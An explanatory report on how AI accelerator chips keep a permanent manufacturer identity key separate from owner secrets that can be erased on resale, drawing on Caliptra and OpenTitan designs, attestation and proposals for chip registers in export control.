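# Manufacturer identity keys and owner resets in AI chips

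## Background: two kinds of secret in one chip

An AI accelerator is a chip, such as a data-centre graphics processor (GPU), built to do the large amounts of arithmetic needed to train and run AI models. Current accelerators can hold two kinds of secret. The first is a random value that the manufacturer writes permanently into the chip. A key derived from this value identifies the chip for as long as it works. The second kind belongs to the chip's owner, who can change or erase it. Examples include credentials for managing the machine and keys that protect the owner's data. The difference between the two kinds matters to few people besides engineers until the owner sells the chip.

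Suppose a data centre sells a used Nvidia H100, a GPU introduced in 2022, to a smaller cloud company abroad. The seller wants to erase all its secrets from the chip before shipping it. A regulator registered the chip when it was new, and after the sale it wants to verify that the chip running in the buyer's racks is the same one. To do that, the regulator needs the chip to hold something that no owner can erase. Can the seller erase all its secrets without also erasing what the regulator needs?

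Sales like the one in this example are already routine. In July 2026, Compute Exchange opened a marketplace for used H100s and the older A100, and buyers had asked it for anywhere from hundreds to tens of thousands of chips, according to SiliconANGLE's *Compute Exchange opens secondary market for used Nvidia H100 and A100 GPUs* (2026). The register is still a proposal. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026) suggests that the US Bureau of Industry and Security, which enforces American export controls, keep a central list of chip serial numbers and owners. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) proposes licensing exemptions for reliable buyers who notify the authorities of every resale or relocation, and *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) proposes an international register with an audit trail from fabrication to deployment.

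### What the seller, the regulator and the buyer want

The seller's wish is standard security practice. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) requires federal bodies to wipe digital media before releasing them for reuse elsewhere. The July draft of NIST's *Guidelines for Media Sanitization* (2025) describes one method, cryptographic erase. If a device encrypted all its data before storing them, the owner can make them unreadable by destroying the encryption key, which typically takes a fraction of a second. The method fails if a copy of the key survives in a backup. The final version, by Chandramouli and Hibbard (2025), still covers cryptographic erase in detail, but NIST (2025) now refers readers to other standards for all other techniques. NIST counts a key as destroyed only if nobody can recover any information about its value afterwards. These guidelines cover storage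 media, not accelerators, but the same logic applies.

A regulator cannot reliably identify a chip by reading the serial number off a label, because labels can be moved. In March 2026 US prosecutors charged three people linked to the server maker Super Micro with smuggling. *US charges three tied to Super Micro Computer with helping smuggle billions* (Singh, Freifeld and Nellis, 2026) reports the allegation that workers used hair dryers to move labels and serial numbers from real servers to dummies, which were kept ready for inspection after the real machines had gone to China. One defendant has pleaded guilty and Super Micro's co-founder denies the charges, according to *Super Micro case ‘fixer’ pleads guilty to sending AI servers to China* (Constantin, 2026). Avellar and Grunewald would therefore use serial numbers only as a first screen, and confirm a chip's identity cryptographically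 while it is switched on.

The buyer wants a machine to which the seller no longer holds a working credential, and it also wants evidence that it has bought a real H100. Counterfeit parts do enter the supply chain, and *Attestation in the age of AI* (2026), from the Trusted Computing Group, an industry body that writes hardware security standards, presents cryptographic identity as a defence against them. If an erasure also removed the chip's identity, the buyer could not distinguish the hardware from a fake.

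Regulators are interested in individual chips because computing power, or compute, is one of the few inputs to AI that they can act on. Sastry, Heim and colleagues (2024), in *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, gave four reasons: large-scale AI work needs thousands of specialised chips and a great deal of electricity, so outsiders can detect it; sellers can withhold physical chips, whereas data and algorithms are easy to copy; computing power is simple to measure; and a handful of companies dominate the supply chain. *Technology to Secure the AI Chip Supply Chain* (2024), from the Washington think tank CNAS, acknowledges that regulating compute becomes less effective over time, since better algorithms need less hardware for the same capability. So far, governments have regulated compute mainly through export controls. The Chip Security Act, which was still a bill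 when The Standard published *Nvidia faces new congressional push to curb China's access to AI chips*, would add location tracking to these controls. Many proposals for regulating compute are called "hardware-enabled mechanisms". CNAS used the term for secure components embedded in AI chips or related hardware. O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development*, define it more broadly, as solutions that pursue an AI policy goal through functions embedded in the hardware that develops and runs AI. Their definition includes network cards and switches, as well as mechanisms that need only a software update to chips already in service.

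### Keys, signatures and fuses

Identifying a chip remotely depends on public-key cryptography, which uses a pair of linked numbers called a private key and a public key. The holder of the private key can compute a number called a signature for any message. Anyone with the public key can check that the signature matches the message, and the check fails if even one character of the message has changed. In practice, nobody can work out the private key from the public key. So if a private key never leaves a chip, a remote checker can confirm that the chip signed a given message without the checker learning the key.

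A public key doesn't show who holds it, so the checker relies on a certificate, which is a signed statement that a particular public key belongs to a particular holder. Typically, the manufacturer guards a root key and uses it to sign a certificate for a second key, which is used on the production line. The production key signs a certificate for the chip's identity key. The identity key certifies an attestation key, which signs the chip's everyday reports and may change when the firmware does. Together these certificates form a certificate chain, which the checker can follow from any report back to the manufacturer's public root key, the only key the checker needs to know in advance.

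The identity key itself often begins in fuses. These are microscopic elements in the silicon, each recording a single bit, which the manufacturer can burn once and nobody can restore. A few hundred of them are enough to store the fused secret, the random value from which the chip computes its identity key. It does this with a key derivation function (KDF), which takes a secret and some other input and returns a new key:

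identity key = KDF(fused secret, "identity")

The same inputs always give the same output, so the chip can recompute the key at every start and has no need to store it. The function runs in one direction only. Someone who got hold of the output could not work back to the secret, nor to other keys that come from the same secret with a different second input. The owner's keys can come from the same kind of function with a different secret, one that the owner can replace:

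storage key = KDF(owner secret, "storage")

When the seller of the H100 replaces the owner secret and keeps no copy, the old storage key and everything encrypted under it are permanently lost. The output of the first line doesn't change. If the designers had also fed the owner secret into the first line, replacing it would have changed the chip's identity, and the regulator's register would now contain a key that no chip can produce. In principle, both parties can have what they want. Whether they get it from a particular chip depends on which inputs its designers used in each line and on what the regulator relies on besides the key.

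It also depends on the firmware, the low-level software that a chip runs from the moment it starts. Anyone able to replace the firmware might get the chip to sign false reports, so a chip commonly starts from a small piece of code that nobody can alter. This code checks the next piece before handing over control, and that piece checks the one after it. Nothing checks the first piece, which belongs to the root of trust, the small part of a chip whose correct behaviour everything else relies on. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026), citing a RAND study, reports that the H100's root of trust rests on keys that Nvidia fuses into the chip at manufacture, and that the chip verifies the signature on its firmware as it starts.

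### One attestation, from nonce to verdict

Attestation is a signed report by which a chip proves to a distant party which device it is and what firmware and settings it runs. The usual vocabulary comes from RFC 9334, a document with only "informational" status from the Internet Engineering Task Force, which develops most of the internet's technical standards. *Remote ATtestation procedureS (RATS) Architecture* (Birkholz, Thaler and colleagues), as the RFC is titled, distinguishes seven roles, of which four matter most here. The attester, in this case the accelerator, produces evidence about itself. The verifier appraises the evidence, and the relying party, here the regulator, acts on the verifier's result. The endorser, usually the manufacturer, vouches for the device's ability to sign evidence properly and keep its keys secret. The endorser must vouch for the root of trust because the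 chip generates no evidence about that part. One organisation may fill several roles. A regulator could run its own verifier, or it could leave the job to the manufacturer, which would then be judging evidence from its own products.

Suppose the regulator wants to check the H100 after the sale, and a separate company runs the verifier. The regulator asks the verifier for a nonce, a random number used once, and sends it to the chip in the buyer's data centre. A protected part of the chip collects claims such as the firmware version and security settings, signs them and the nonce with the attestation key, and returns the signed claims with its certificates. The regulator forwards this evidence to the verifier without reading it. The verifier follows the certificate chain up to the manufacturer's root key and checks that no certificate in the chain has been revoked. It then checks the signature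 and compares the nonce with the one it issued, to rule out a replay of an earlier reply. Finally, it compares the reported firmware and settings with known-good values, probably from the manufacturer, and sends the regulator a signed result.

A positive result at this point means that the chip is a genuine H100 in good order, but not yet that it is the registered one. Birkholz and colleagues make the same point about office laptops. A company may want to admit only its own machines to its network, but a manufacturer's endorsement covers every healthy laptop of that make. The regulator therefore has to look up this chip's own identity key in the register, and the verdict depends on whether it finds a match. Someone must also act on the verdict, because, as the Trusted Computing Group observes, a verifier does nothing for security if it only files its results where nobody looks.

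The nonce shows that the chip signed its report after the nonce went out, but not how old the reported values are, which matters for anything the chip counts or logs. For example, a chip could answer within two seconds and still report a figure that it read at start-up three weeks earlier. If the verifier issues the nonce at time *s* and appraises the reply at time *g*, a small *g* − *s* is enough to establish that the signature is fresh. To limit the age of a value in the report, the verifier must also trust the chip's statement of how long it held that value before signing, *a*, and check that *g* − *s* + *a* < limit.

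Birkholz and colleagues add that in many cases the owner must be unable to extract or alter the attestation keys, since an owner who could do so could forge evidence. The company that bought the H100 must therefore be unable to read or change these keys, even though it has the chip in its own building and may do almost anything else with it.

### Where state lives and which reset reaches it

An identity key lets an overseer identify which chip has responded. The overseer is the regulator, manufacturer or treaty body that checks chips it does not hold. It may also rely on other data, such as a usage count, a licence or a log. Such data is called oversight state, and what happens to it in a reset depends on where it is stored.

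State can be stored in four places. The first is permanent storage that the manufacturer sets, such as the fused secret and the code in read-only memory. The second is storage on the chip that keeps its contents without power but that the owner can rewrite. It holds the owner secret and the owner's settings. The third is temporary storage, which holds working data and the keys for a current connection only while the chip has power. The fourth is outside the chip, in the overseer's records, which include the register.

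There are also three kinds of reset. A power reset restarts the chip, clearing working memory and session keys but leaving permanent storage unchanged. An owner reset erases or replaces the owner's secrets and settings, and the owner can start it. A reset by the manufacturer requires authority that only the manufacturer has, such as a command signed with its private key, and it can reach storage that the owner cannot. NIST's draft uses "manufacturer resets" for a function that returns a device to its factory state, but the user starts that function, so it is an owner reset as defined here.

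In a chip whose designers have kept the two kinds of secret apart, the resets have these effects:

| Where the state lives | Example | Power reset | Owner reset | Reset by the manufacturer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed at manufacture | Fused secret | Stays | Stays | Burnt fuses stay burnt, though the manufacturer can stop vouching for the key |
| Held for the owner | Owner secret, settings | Stays | Goes | Goes, if the manufacturer so designed it |
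| Held only while powered | Session keys | Goes | Goes, if the reset includes a restart | Goes, if the reset includes a restart |
| Held by the overseer | Register entry | Stays | Stays | Stays, but may no longer match the chip |

This scheme does not specify where a usage count must be stored. Designers could put it in the storage that an owner reset wipes or in storage that only the manufacturer can reach, or they could have the chip report it regularly to the overseer, who would keep the record. The identity key survives an owner reset in all three designs. In the first design, however, the regulator would recognise its H100 after the sale but find the count back at zero.

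## How a chip receives a permanent identity at the factory

Newly made chips of the same design have the same circuits and blank fuses, so none has its own identity. The manufacturer has to put a different secret into each chip, read out the matching public key, certify that key, and then close the interfaces it used for these steps. The regulator in the H100 example doesn't see any of these steps but relies on all of them whenever it accepts an attestation.

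Caliptra is an open-source root of trust with public documentation for the whole process. Microsoft established it with AMD, Google and Nvidia in 2022. It is a small block of circuitry that chipmakers build into a larger chip. *Caliptra* (2025), a presentation from CHIPS Alliance, the consortium that hosts the project, lists CPUs, GPUs and solid-state drives as targets. The main specification (CHIPS Alliance, 2024) gives the block's size as about a quarter of a square millimetre and records commitments to use it in Google's and Microsoft's own cloud chips and in AMD's server chips. The H100 is older than this specification, so Caliptra shows how the method works but not what is inside that GPU.

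### Where the secret comes from

Caliptra's fused secret, which its documents call the Unique Device Secret, is a 512-bit number. If the numbers are truly random, the probability that a billion chips include even one matching pair is about (10⁹)² / 2⁵¹³, or less than one in 10¹³⁶. Any duplicates would come from a faulty random number generator or from someone in the factory loading the same number twice.

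The chip can generate the secret number itself, so that no factory machine needs to know it. A tester requests this through the chip's debug port and restarts the chip. According to the CHIPS Alliance's *Caliptra* ROM specification, code in read-only memory then confirms that the chip is still in its manufacturing state and takes 512 bits from the internal random number generator. The code sends these bits to the fuse controller 32 or 64 at a time, then has the controller compute a checksum, which locks that group of fuses against further programming. The same code tests whether the generator is working properly. By default, one test fails if an output wire repeats the same bit 41 times in a row.

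Alternatively, factory equipment can supply the number. This might be a hardware security module (HSM), a tamper-resistant computer that stores and uses keys. CHIPS Alliance advises manufacturers to consider whether any step in this process could leak a secret or load the same one into several chips. Two chips with the same secret would have the same identity key, so a regulator could not tell them apart in its register. CHIPS Alliance's draft *Caliptra* 2.1 specification adds the option of combining the chip's own random output with a value from the factory. If the mixing is sound, an attacker would need both values to reconstruct the secret.

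A chip can also use a circuit called a physical unclonable function (PUF) to regenerate its secret from physical irregularities that differ from chip to chip. One kind of PUF uses ring oscillators, which are loops of logic gates that switch back and forth at speeds affected by tiny differences between transistors. The chip can compare pairs of oscillators and record a 1 or a 0 depending on which is faster. *TrustToken, a Trusted SoC solution for Non-Trusted Intellectual Property (IP)s* (2022) uses a ring-oscillator PUF to generate keys on a reprogrammable chip.

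Temperature and age shift these measurements slightly, so designs of this kind usually need stored correction data, which may be outside the chip. Caliptra's main specification has a provision for loading PUF data from flash memory at start-up, although CHIPS Alliance was still analysing its security and might remove it. If a chip needed such data to reproduce its identity key, an owner who wiped the flash could leave it unable to do so, even though the silicon had not changed.

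### How the chip hides the secret

An attacker with the right equipment can open a chip and read its fuses, so Caliptra encrypts the secret stored there. The decryption key can be shared by a whole class of chips, or it can come from a physically unclonable function (PUF) and be unique to each chip, which CHIPS Alliance prefers. A shared key is part of the circuit design, so an attacker could buy one chip, destroy it to read the key, and then use the key against all the others, though they would still have to read each target's fuses. Even so, CHIPS Alliance advises treating any secret built into the circuit design as worthless after "a number of quarters".

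When the chip starts from a full power-off, hardware decrypts the secret into a key vault that software cannot read, then clears the decryption key and the working copy of the fuse contents. Code in read-only memory can tell the hardware to use the key in a particular slot without reading the key itself. The chip erases the decrypted secret as soon as it has derived what it needs, so for almost all of the chip's running time, the secret exists only as ciphertext in the fuses. CHIPS Alliance also requires safeguards for fuse controller registers that hold secrets, such as clearing them after a single read or when someone turns on debugging.

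### DICE: one secret, many keys

Because the fused secret stays the same when the firmware changes, a key derived from the secret alone would identify the chip, but its signatures wouldn't show whether the chip was running good or bad firmware. The Device Identifier Composition Engine (DICE), an industry standard that Caliptra follows, solves this by making the keys depend on the firmware too.

*The Lazarus Effect* (2020) describes the basic procedure. After a reset, fixed code computes a hash, a short digital fingerprint, of the first piece of software that anyone can change. It feeds this hash and the fused secret into a one-way function. It then blocks access to the fused secret until the next reset and gives the result to the software it has just measured:

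first layer's secret = KDF(fused secret, hash of first changeable code)

That software can do the same for whatever it starts next:

next layer's secret = KDF(first layer's secret, hash of next layer's code)

Changing one bit of a layer's code changes that layer's secret and the secrets of all later layers. The method needs very little hardware, and the chipmakers NXP and Microchip had adopted it by 2020.

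For a register, however, the identity key must not change with the firmware. Caliptra achieves this by deriving the identity key before it measures any firmware. In simplified form, the ROM specification has:

identity secret = KDF(fused secret, "idevid_cdi")

identity key = key pair generated from KDF(identity secret, "idevid_ecc_key")

The quoted labels are fixed text in read-only memory, and no input to either line depends on the firmware or the owner. In Caliptra, the resulting identity is called IDevID, short for initial device identifier. The chip also uses the same identity secret to derive a second identity key pair for ML-DSA-87, a signature algorithm designed to resist attacks by quantum computers.

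The keys that depend on firmware come later in the chain, after an owner-specific key. *Mjolnir* (2026) divides Caliptra's boot into three stages: the read-only code, the First Mutable Code and the Runtime. The key for the First Mutable Code depends on a hash of that code and on security settings, including whether debugging is on. The Runtime's key also depends on a hash of the Runtime firmware. Each stage signs a certificate for the next stage's key that lists these measurements, and makes its own private key inaccessible to the next stage. The read-only code erases the identity private key before it loads any firmware.

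An attacker who exploits a flaw to take control of a registered chip's Runtime firmware can misuse the Runtime's key, but cannot compute the identity key or sign with it. When the owner installs a patch and restarts the chip, the hash changes and the Runtime gets a new key. A verifier can then refuse any certificate that lists the old firmware, and the regulator's register entry remains correct throughout. To preserve this separation, Caliptra requires a restart to replace the First Mutable Code. Otherwise, the chip would have to keep its identity key available while running.

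### From blank fuses to a certificate

CHIPS Alliance's *Caliptra Subsystem Provisioning Guide* sets out the factory sequence. In outline:

1. The tester takes the chip out of its raw state, in which all fuses are blank, and into a test state with the debug interfaces open.
2. The tester checks the silicon and burns in tokens, which work like passwords for later changes of state.
3. The tester moves the chip to the manufacturing state. There it burns in hashes of the keys that will authenticate firmware, and starts the programming of the fused secret.
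4. The chip derives its identity key and produces a certificate signing request, which contains the public half.
5. The tester forwards the request to an HSM, which checks it and signs the certificate.
6. The tester moves the chip to a production state, which closes the debug interfaces.

The chip signs its certificate request with the identity private key. The signature proves that the requester holds the key, but not that the requester is a chip, since anyone can generate a key pair on a laptop and sign a request with it. CHIPS Alliance acknowledges that version 1.0 of Caliptra had this weakness. An attacker between the chip and the HSM could submit their own request and get a genuine certificate for a key that was not in any chip. In version 2.0, the chip adds a keyed checksum to the request, computed with a secret from the manufacturer, and the HSM verifies it before signing the certificate.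 This protection fails if the secret leaks. The guide also recommends keeping the HSM on an isolated network, but none of its advice is compulsory.

The finished certificate has an expiry date of 31 December 9999. It contains no secrets and does not have to be stored in the fuses. The manufacturer can put the signature in the larger chip's permanent storage or on a server, which is convenient because an ML-DSA-87 signature is 4,627 bytes. If a reset deleted the certificate, anyone with a copy could put it back.

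Who signs the certificate depends on who the chip is for. *Provisioning Flows for Caliptra Subsystem*, by Trippel, Munjal and colleagues, distinguishes three cases. A manufacturer selling on the open market certifies the key itself. A manufacturer building chips for one customer can ship them with the fused secret but no certificate, and the customer certifies the keys when the chips arrive. A company that makes chips for its own use both fuses the secret and certifies the keys. In the latter two cases, the certificate chain leads back to the company that owns the chips. A regulator checking a cloud provider's in-house accelerators would therefore be relying on the provider's own certificates, and the provider could certify a key held on an ordinary server. To avoid this, the regulator would need independent evidence from the factory, such as an inspector's record of the public keys.

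The last step, closing the interfaces, also relies on fuses. They encode the chip's lifecycle state, which can only move forward, so no power reset or owner reset can return a finished chip to the manufacturing state. In production, only the debug interface to the circuit that controls the lifecycle stays open. Engineers sometimes need to debug a faulty chip after that, so Caliptra has a way to reopen access. The chip issues a random challenge, and the engineer must return it signed with a key whose hash the manufacturer burned in at the factory. Caliptra clears its secrets before the debug port opens, so the engineer cannot read them.

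When a chip is returned to the manufacturer for analysis, it can be put into a return state that gives access to its test circuits as well as its debug port. Caliptra's lifecycle controller is based on one from OpenTitan, another open-source root of trust. In OpenTitan's *Device Life Cycle*, a production chip needs a token to enter the return state, and a chip in the final production state, PROD_END, cannot enter it at all. A manufacturer following this design therefore has to decide at the factory whether it will ever want to examine the chip this way.

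### What the manufacturer keeps

Processors with Intel's Software Guard Extensions (SGX), a feature that isolates sensitive programs in protected areas of memory, have two root keys in their fuses. Intel keeps a record of one, the root provisioning key. Intel says it generates the other, the root seal key, at random, burns it into the processor and then removes all traces of it from its own systems.

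Intel's retained copy of the root provisioning key allows it to recognise its processors remotely. A processor derives further keys from the root provisioning key and the security version numbers of its firmware. Intel can derive the same keys from its copy, so it can tell whether a request for attestation credentials comes from a genuine processor. After a security update, the processor derives a new key, which Intel can also derive and certify without having the processor back in the factory. However, anyone who obtained Intel's records could also derive these keys and impersonate the processors.

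The seal key protects data that SGX programs store on disk. Intel does not need to compute it and has good reason not to be able to, because without a copy Intel cannot decrypt customers' data, even under a court order. But customers have to trust that the erasure happened, because an outsider cannot tell from inspecting a processor whether a copy of its key still exists elsewhere.

The same choice arises for any identity key that begins as a fused secret:

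| How the chip got its secret | What the manufacturer has afterwards | What it can do later |
|---|---|---|
| The chip generated it, or regenerates it from a PUF | The public key and the certificate | Revoke or reissue the certificate |
| Factory equipment supplied it, and the manufacturer erased its copy | The same, if the erasure was complete | The same, though outsiders cannot confirm the erasure |
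| Factory equipment supplied it, and the manufacturer kept a copy | The secret as well | Also sign as the chip, and compute new keys for it after firmware updates |

In all three cases, a manufacturer that controls the certificate root could also certify a key that belongs to no chip, making a nonexistent chip appear genuine. It could not use that key to impersonate a chip whose public key a regulator had already recorded, because the keys would not match. Impersonation would require the registered chip's private key, which the manufacturer can compute only if it has kept a copy of the chip's secret. A regulator worried about the manufacturer's honesty should therefore record public keys as early as possible and prefer chips that generate their own secrets.

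### What "fixed at manufacture" guarantees

If a manufacturer has provisioned a chip properly, its identity key survives every firmware update and owner reset. Nobody can then replace the key with one of their choosing, because burning a fuse is irreversible.

A manufacturer can revoke a chip's certificate, and CHIPS Alliance recommends that chipmakers run an online service where verifiers can check whether a certificate is still valid. After revocation, the chip still produces correct signatures, but verifiers no longer accept its key. A new authority can also sign a new certificate for the same public key. Although CHIPS Alliance describes the IDevID certificate as "non-renewable", the specification explicitly allows an owner's certificate authority to do this. If a manufacturer's signing key leaked, the manufacturer could revoke the certificates it had signed with that key and certify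 the same chips again under a new one. It would need a reliable list of the chips' public keys, but not the chips themselves. An overseer should therefore index its register by public key, which stays the same when the certificate changes.

The secret can also be destroyed. In Caliptra, a blank fuse represents 0 and a burnt one 1, so burning all the remaining fuses turns the secret into a row of ones. This is meant for chips at the end of their lives. The provisioning guide allows a chip to enter its scrap state, where this erasure takes place, from any other state and without a token. However, the main specification directs chipmakers seeking US government certification of their cryptography to require authorisation for the erasure, and leaves the details to them. Whether an owner can destroy a chip's identity therefore depends on the product. If an owner did so, the chip could no longer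 answer as the registered one. An overseer would notice the missing response, but could not tell from that alone whether the owner had scrapped the chip, lost it or switched it off.

Anyone who extracts a chip's permanent secret can sign as that chip from anywhere, and the manufacturer cannot give the chip a new one. CHIPS Alliance therefore aims to reduce how much owners depend on the identity key in daily operation. Caliptra lets owners add their own randomness after delivery and uses it to derive a separate key, which someone who had already stolen the factory secret could not compute.

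## How owner keys are kept separate from the identity key

A chip can give each owner a fresh set of keys while its identity key stays the same. It can derive both from one fused secret, combining the secret with a fixed label to get the identity key and with a replaceable value to get the owner's keys. OpenTitan and Caliptra both work this way, but they differ in how often an owner can replace the value and in whether a regulator who distrusts the owner could rely on the resulting keys.

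### A worked example

Call the fused secret F and the owner secret s. The chip computes:

identity key = KDF(F, "identity")

owner key = KDF(F, s)

Deriving the owner key from both F and s ties it to one chip. A thief who copied s out of the chip's memory would still lack F, and another chip given the same s would produce a different key. If the chip needs the owner key for signing, it uses the function's output as a seed to compute a private and a public key. It then uses its identity key to sign a certificate for the owner's public key, so a verifier can tell which chip the owner key belongs to.

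Suppose the H100 worked like this. The seller erases s, and the chip generates a new random value, s′, for the buyer:

| | Before the sale | After the sale |
|---|---|---|
| Identity key | KDF(F, "identity") | KDF(F, "identity") |
| Regulator's register entry | Matches the chip | Still matches |
| Owner key | KDF(F, s) | KDF(F, s′) |
| Certificate for the owner key | Carries the identity key's signature | A new certificate, with a signature from the same identity key |
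| Data encrypted under the seller's key | Readable | Unreadable |

The buyer has the chip, with F still inside it, but cannot compute KDF(F, s) without s. The new owner key does not help, because the function is one-way. If the chip let its owner enter values for s, the buyer could keep guessing until one produced a key that opened the seller's files. With 256 random bits, there are about 10⁷⁷ values to try. If s were a six-digit PIN, there would be only a million, and the buyer would soon find the key. The seller cannot compute the buyer's key even with a complete record of s, because the computation requires both s′ and F.

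With these two formulas, an owner who could choose s freely might still set it to the word "identity" and receive the identity key as an owner key. Designers can prevent this by giving each formula its own fixed label, as in KDF(F, "owner" ‖ s), where ‖ means joining two values end to end. They also have to make the joined string unambiguous, because "ab" followed by "c" makes the same string as "a" followed by "bc". OpenTitan's *Identities and Root Keys* requires that different sets of inputs never produce the same joined string, and suggests giving every input a fixed width.

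A more serious mistake would be to use the owner secret in the identity key:

identity key = KDF(F, "identity" ‖ s)

If an owner reset also replaced the identity key, each reset would change the chip's identity and leave it without a certificate. The manufacturer could certify the new key, but with the old key gone, it would have no remote evidence that the request came from a real chip. The chip could provide that evidence by signing the new key with the old one just before the reset, but a smuggler could skip that step to get a working accelerator whose new key can't be traced to its old identity.

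Some honest owners would also like to be able to replace the identity key, because a permanent identity lets anyone who has recorded the public key, including a former owner, recognise the chip later. Designers can address this concern without changing the identity key. In OpenTitan's *Device Attestation*, owners who deal with several outside services derive a separate identity for each, so the services never need to see the permanent one.

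### OpenTitan's two branches

OpenTitan calls the manufacturer the Silicon Creator and its customer the Silicon Owner. A chip starts in four stages. The first is code in read-only memory. The second, the ROM extension, is in flash memory and carries the Creator's signature. Control then passes to the owner's code for the last two stages, a bootloader and a kernel, which carry the owner's signature.

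In OpenTitan's scheme, writing KDF for the hardware function that it calls KM_DERIVE, the first key is:

Creator root key = KDF(root key, diversification key ‖ health state ‖ device identifier ‖ ROM extension descriptor ‖ hardware revision secret)

The factory writes the root key into one-time-programmable memory, the same kind of storage as fuses, and the diversification key into flash. From then on, software can read neither. The health state covers the chip's lifecycle state, its debug mode and a hash of the read-only code. The device identifier is a 256-bit number that anyone may read, and the hardware revision secret is part of the circuit. The owner contributes no secret to any of this. Two branches grow from the Creator root key:

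Creator Identity = key pair from KDF(Creator root key, identity constant)

Owner intermediate key = KDF(Creator root key, Owner root secret ‖ software binding value)

Owner Identity = key pair from KDF(Owner intermediate key, owner constant)

The Creator root key corresponds to F here, and the Owner root secret corresponds to s. The two constants are labels in the circuit that software cannot read. This report calls the Creator Identity the identity key. The owner's encryption keys are also derived from the Owner intermediate key, so replacing the Owner root secret changes both those keys and the Owner Identity.

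The owner neither chooses nor sees the Owner root secret, and owner software can never read it. According to OpenTitan, the ROM extension replaces the secret when the chip changes owners, drawing the new value from a random source as strong as the key hardware. If the hardware and the manufacturer's code work as documented, a buyer therefore doesn't have to worry that the seller kept a copy.

The manufacturer can define the ROM extension descriptor as either a hash of the ROM extension or a tag that stays constant across approved updates. With a hash, every update to that code changes the Creator Identity, so an owner who installed an update could leave the chip with an identity that its original certificate no longer covered. OpenTitan warns that without a shared registry, the next owner would have to trust a certificate supplied by the current one. A regulator's register would need either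 the tag, which keeps the identity constant across approved updates, or a reliable way to record the new key after every update.

Including the lifecycle state in the key derivation protects the owner from the manufacturer. The Creator controls the token for the return state, and a dishonest manufacturer might try to use the debug access there to impersonate a customer. But the Creator root key is different in the return state, and so is every key below it. The Creator Identity also changes, so a chip in the return state could not identify itself as the registered chip. The hardware also erases the owner's flash before the chip enters that state, and OpenTitan does not let the chip go back to production.

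### Why the Creator's key disappears before owner code runs

The ROM extension must erase the Creator Identity private key from memory before it starts the owner's bootloader. According to OpenTitan, this is necessary because the design cannot shield the ROM extension's secrets from the stages that run after it.

If the Creator Identity key stayed in memory, the bootloader could copy it to an outside server, because the bootloader can be any code the owner has signed. The owner could then generate a key pair on a laptop, certify it as the chip's Owner Identity, and answer a regulator's checks without the chip. Because the Creator Identity survives every owner reset, the owner could continue to sign as the chip even after selling it.

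On an ordinary start the ROM extension doesn't derive the key at all. Owner software that needs a new certificate has to request one:

1. The kernel writes a request into a register that keeps its contents when the processor restarts, then restarts the chip.
2. The ROM extension verifies the bootloader and, if necessary, generates a new Owner Identity key pair.
3. The ROM extension derives the Creator Identity key, signs a certificate for the Owner Identity, and erases the Creator's key.
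4. The bootloader generates a new attestation key, certifies it with the Owner Identity, and erases the Owner Identity private key.
5. The kernel checks the finished chain and clears the request.

The ROM extension can also repeat the check automatically at start-up by comparing a keyed checksum of the certificate and the Owner Identity seed with a stored result. If the two differ, it issues a new certificate. In both cases, the owner's code receives a certificate but never handles the key that signed it. That code also cannot make the key hardware derive the Creator's key again. In OpenTitan's recommended interface, the hardware moves from the Creator root key to the Owner intermediate key and then to the owner's root key, and it cannot go back until the next restart.

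### Why new boot software can change the Owner Identity

The software binding value ties the owner's keys to the owner's boot software. It comes from a tag in the signed manifest that accompanies the bootloader. If the owner finds a serious flaw in the bootloader, they can sign a corrected version with a new tag. The chip then derives new keys, and an attacker who reinstalled the flawed version could not obtain them.

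The ROM extension replaces the Owner root secret whenever this tag changes, just as it does when the chip changes hands. Restoring the old tag does not bring back the old keys, so the owner has to decrypt anything it wants to keep before changing the tag. Routine updates don't have to change it. OpenTitan expects the Owner Identity to last as long as the same owner has the chip, which is consistent with changing the tag only in an emergency. A new Owner Identity alone would not show a regulator that the chip had been sold.

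### Caliptra's LDevID and field entropy

Caliptra gives the owner a second device identity called LDevID, short for local device identifier. It depends on 256 bits of fuses that the factory leaves for the owner, whose contents CHIPS Alliance calls field entropy. The derivation in CHIPS Alliance's ROM specification starts from the identity secret, the same value that produces the IDevID key:

intermediate value = HMAC(identity secret, "ldevid_cdi")

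LDevID secret = HMAC(intermediate value, field entropy)

LDevID key = key pair from KDF(LDevID secret, "ldevid_ecc_key")

HMAC is a keyed one-way function. The chip mixes in field entropy only in the second line, after deriving its IDevID key, so no field entropy an owner burns can change the chip's permanent identity.

The read-only code signs a certificate for the LDevID key with the IDevID private key, then immediately erases that private key. The LDevID secret overwrites the identity secret in the chip's key vault. The keys for the First Mutable Code and the Runtime are derived from the LDevID secret, so new field entropy changes them too. The owner's firmware-signing key enters the derivation one level below the LDevID, at the First Mutable Code. An owner can therefore change its signing key or boot software and keep the same LDevID, whereas in OpenTitan a new bootloader tag results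 in a new Owner Identity.

Version 2.1 of the ROM keeps two extra secrets, for tasks such as ownership transfer, that give the same keys after every firmware update. One comes from the identity secret and the other from the LDevID secret, and new field entropy changes only the second. An owner could misuse the first by encrypting data under a key derived from it with no other secret involved, because the chip could still produce that key for the next owner.

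#### Who may write field entropy

The device owner is meant to write field entropy after delivery, using a command that the chipmaker must provide. CHIPS Alliance specifies the command's main steps. The command accepts a value from outside the chip, mixes it with output from the chip's random number generator, and burns the result into the first free slot. If no slot is free, the command fails. Because of the mixing, the result is still a good random number even if the owner supplies a poor one, and a record of the supplied number doesn't reveal the field entropy.

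The chipmaker must also restrict the command to the chip's owner, since anyone else who could use it could use up the slots. The chipmaker decides how the chip recognises its owner. On a rented server, for instance, the chip would have to distinguish the cloud company that owns it from a customer with administrator access. The owner doesn't have to write to the slots. If they are all blank, the chip derives an LDevID from a row of zeros, and the fused secret still makes the result unique.

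#### How often an owner can write it

CHIPS Alliance's documents disagree about the number of slots. The main specification describes four slots of 8 bytes in one passage and two of 16 bytes in another, and the CHIPS Alliance draft for version 2.1 has two of 16. The fuse map in the CHIPS Alliance provisioning guide, like the 2.1 ROM specification, has four of 8. The total is 256 bits either way, but the layout determines how many fresh starts a chip has in its lifetime and how much protection each one gives. The last column shows how many values an attacker who had already stolen the chip's factory secrets might have to try in order to find the new LDevID key:

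| Layout | Writes in the chip's lifetime | Random bits in each write | Values to try after one write |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two 16-byte slots | 2 | 128 | About 3 × 10³⁸ |
| Four 8-byte slots | 4 | 64 | About 2 × 10¹⁹ |

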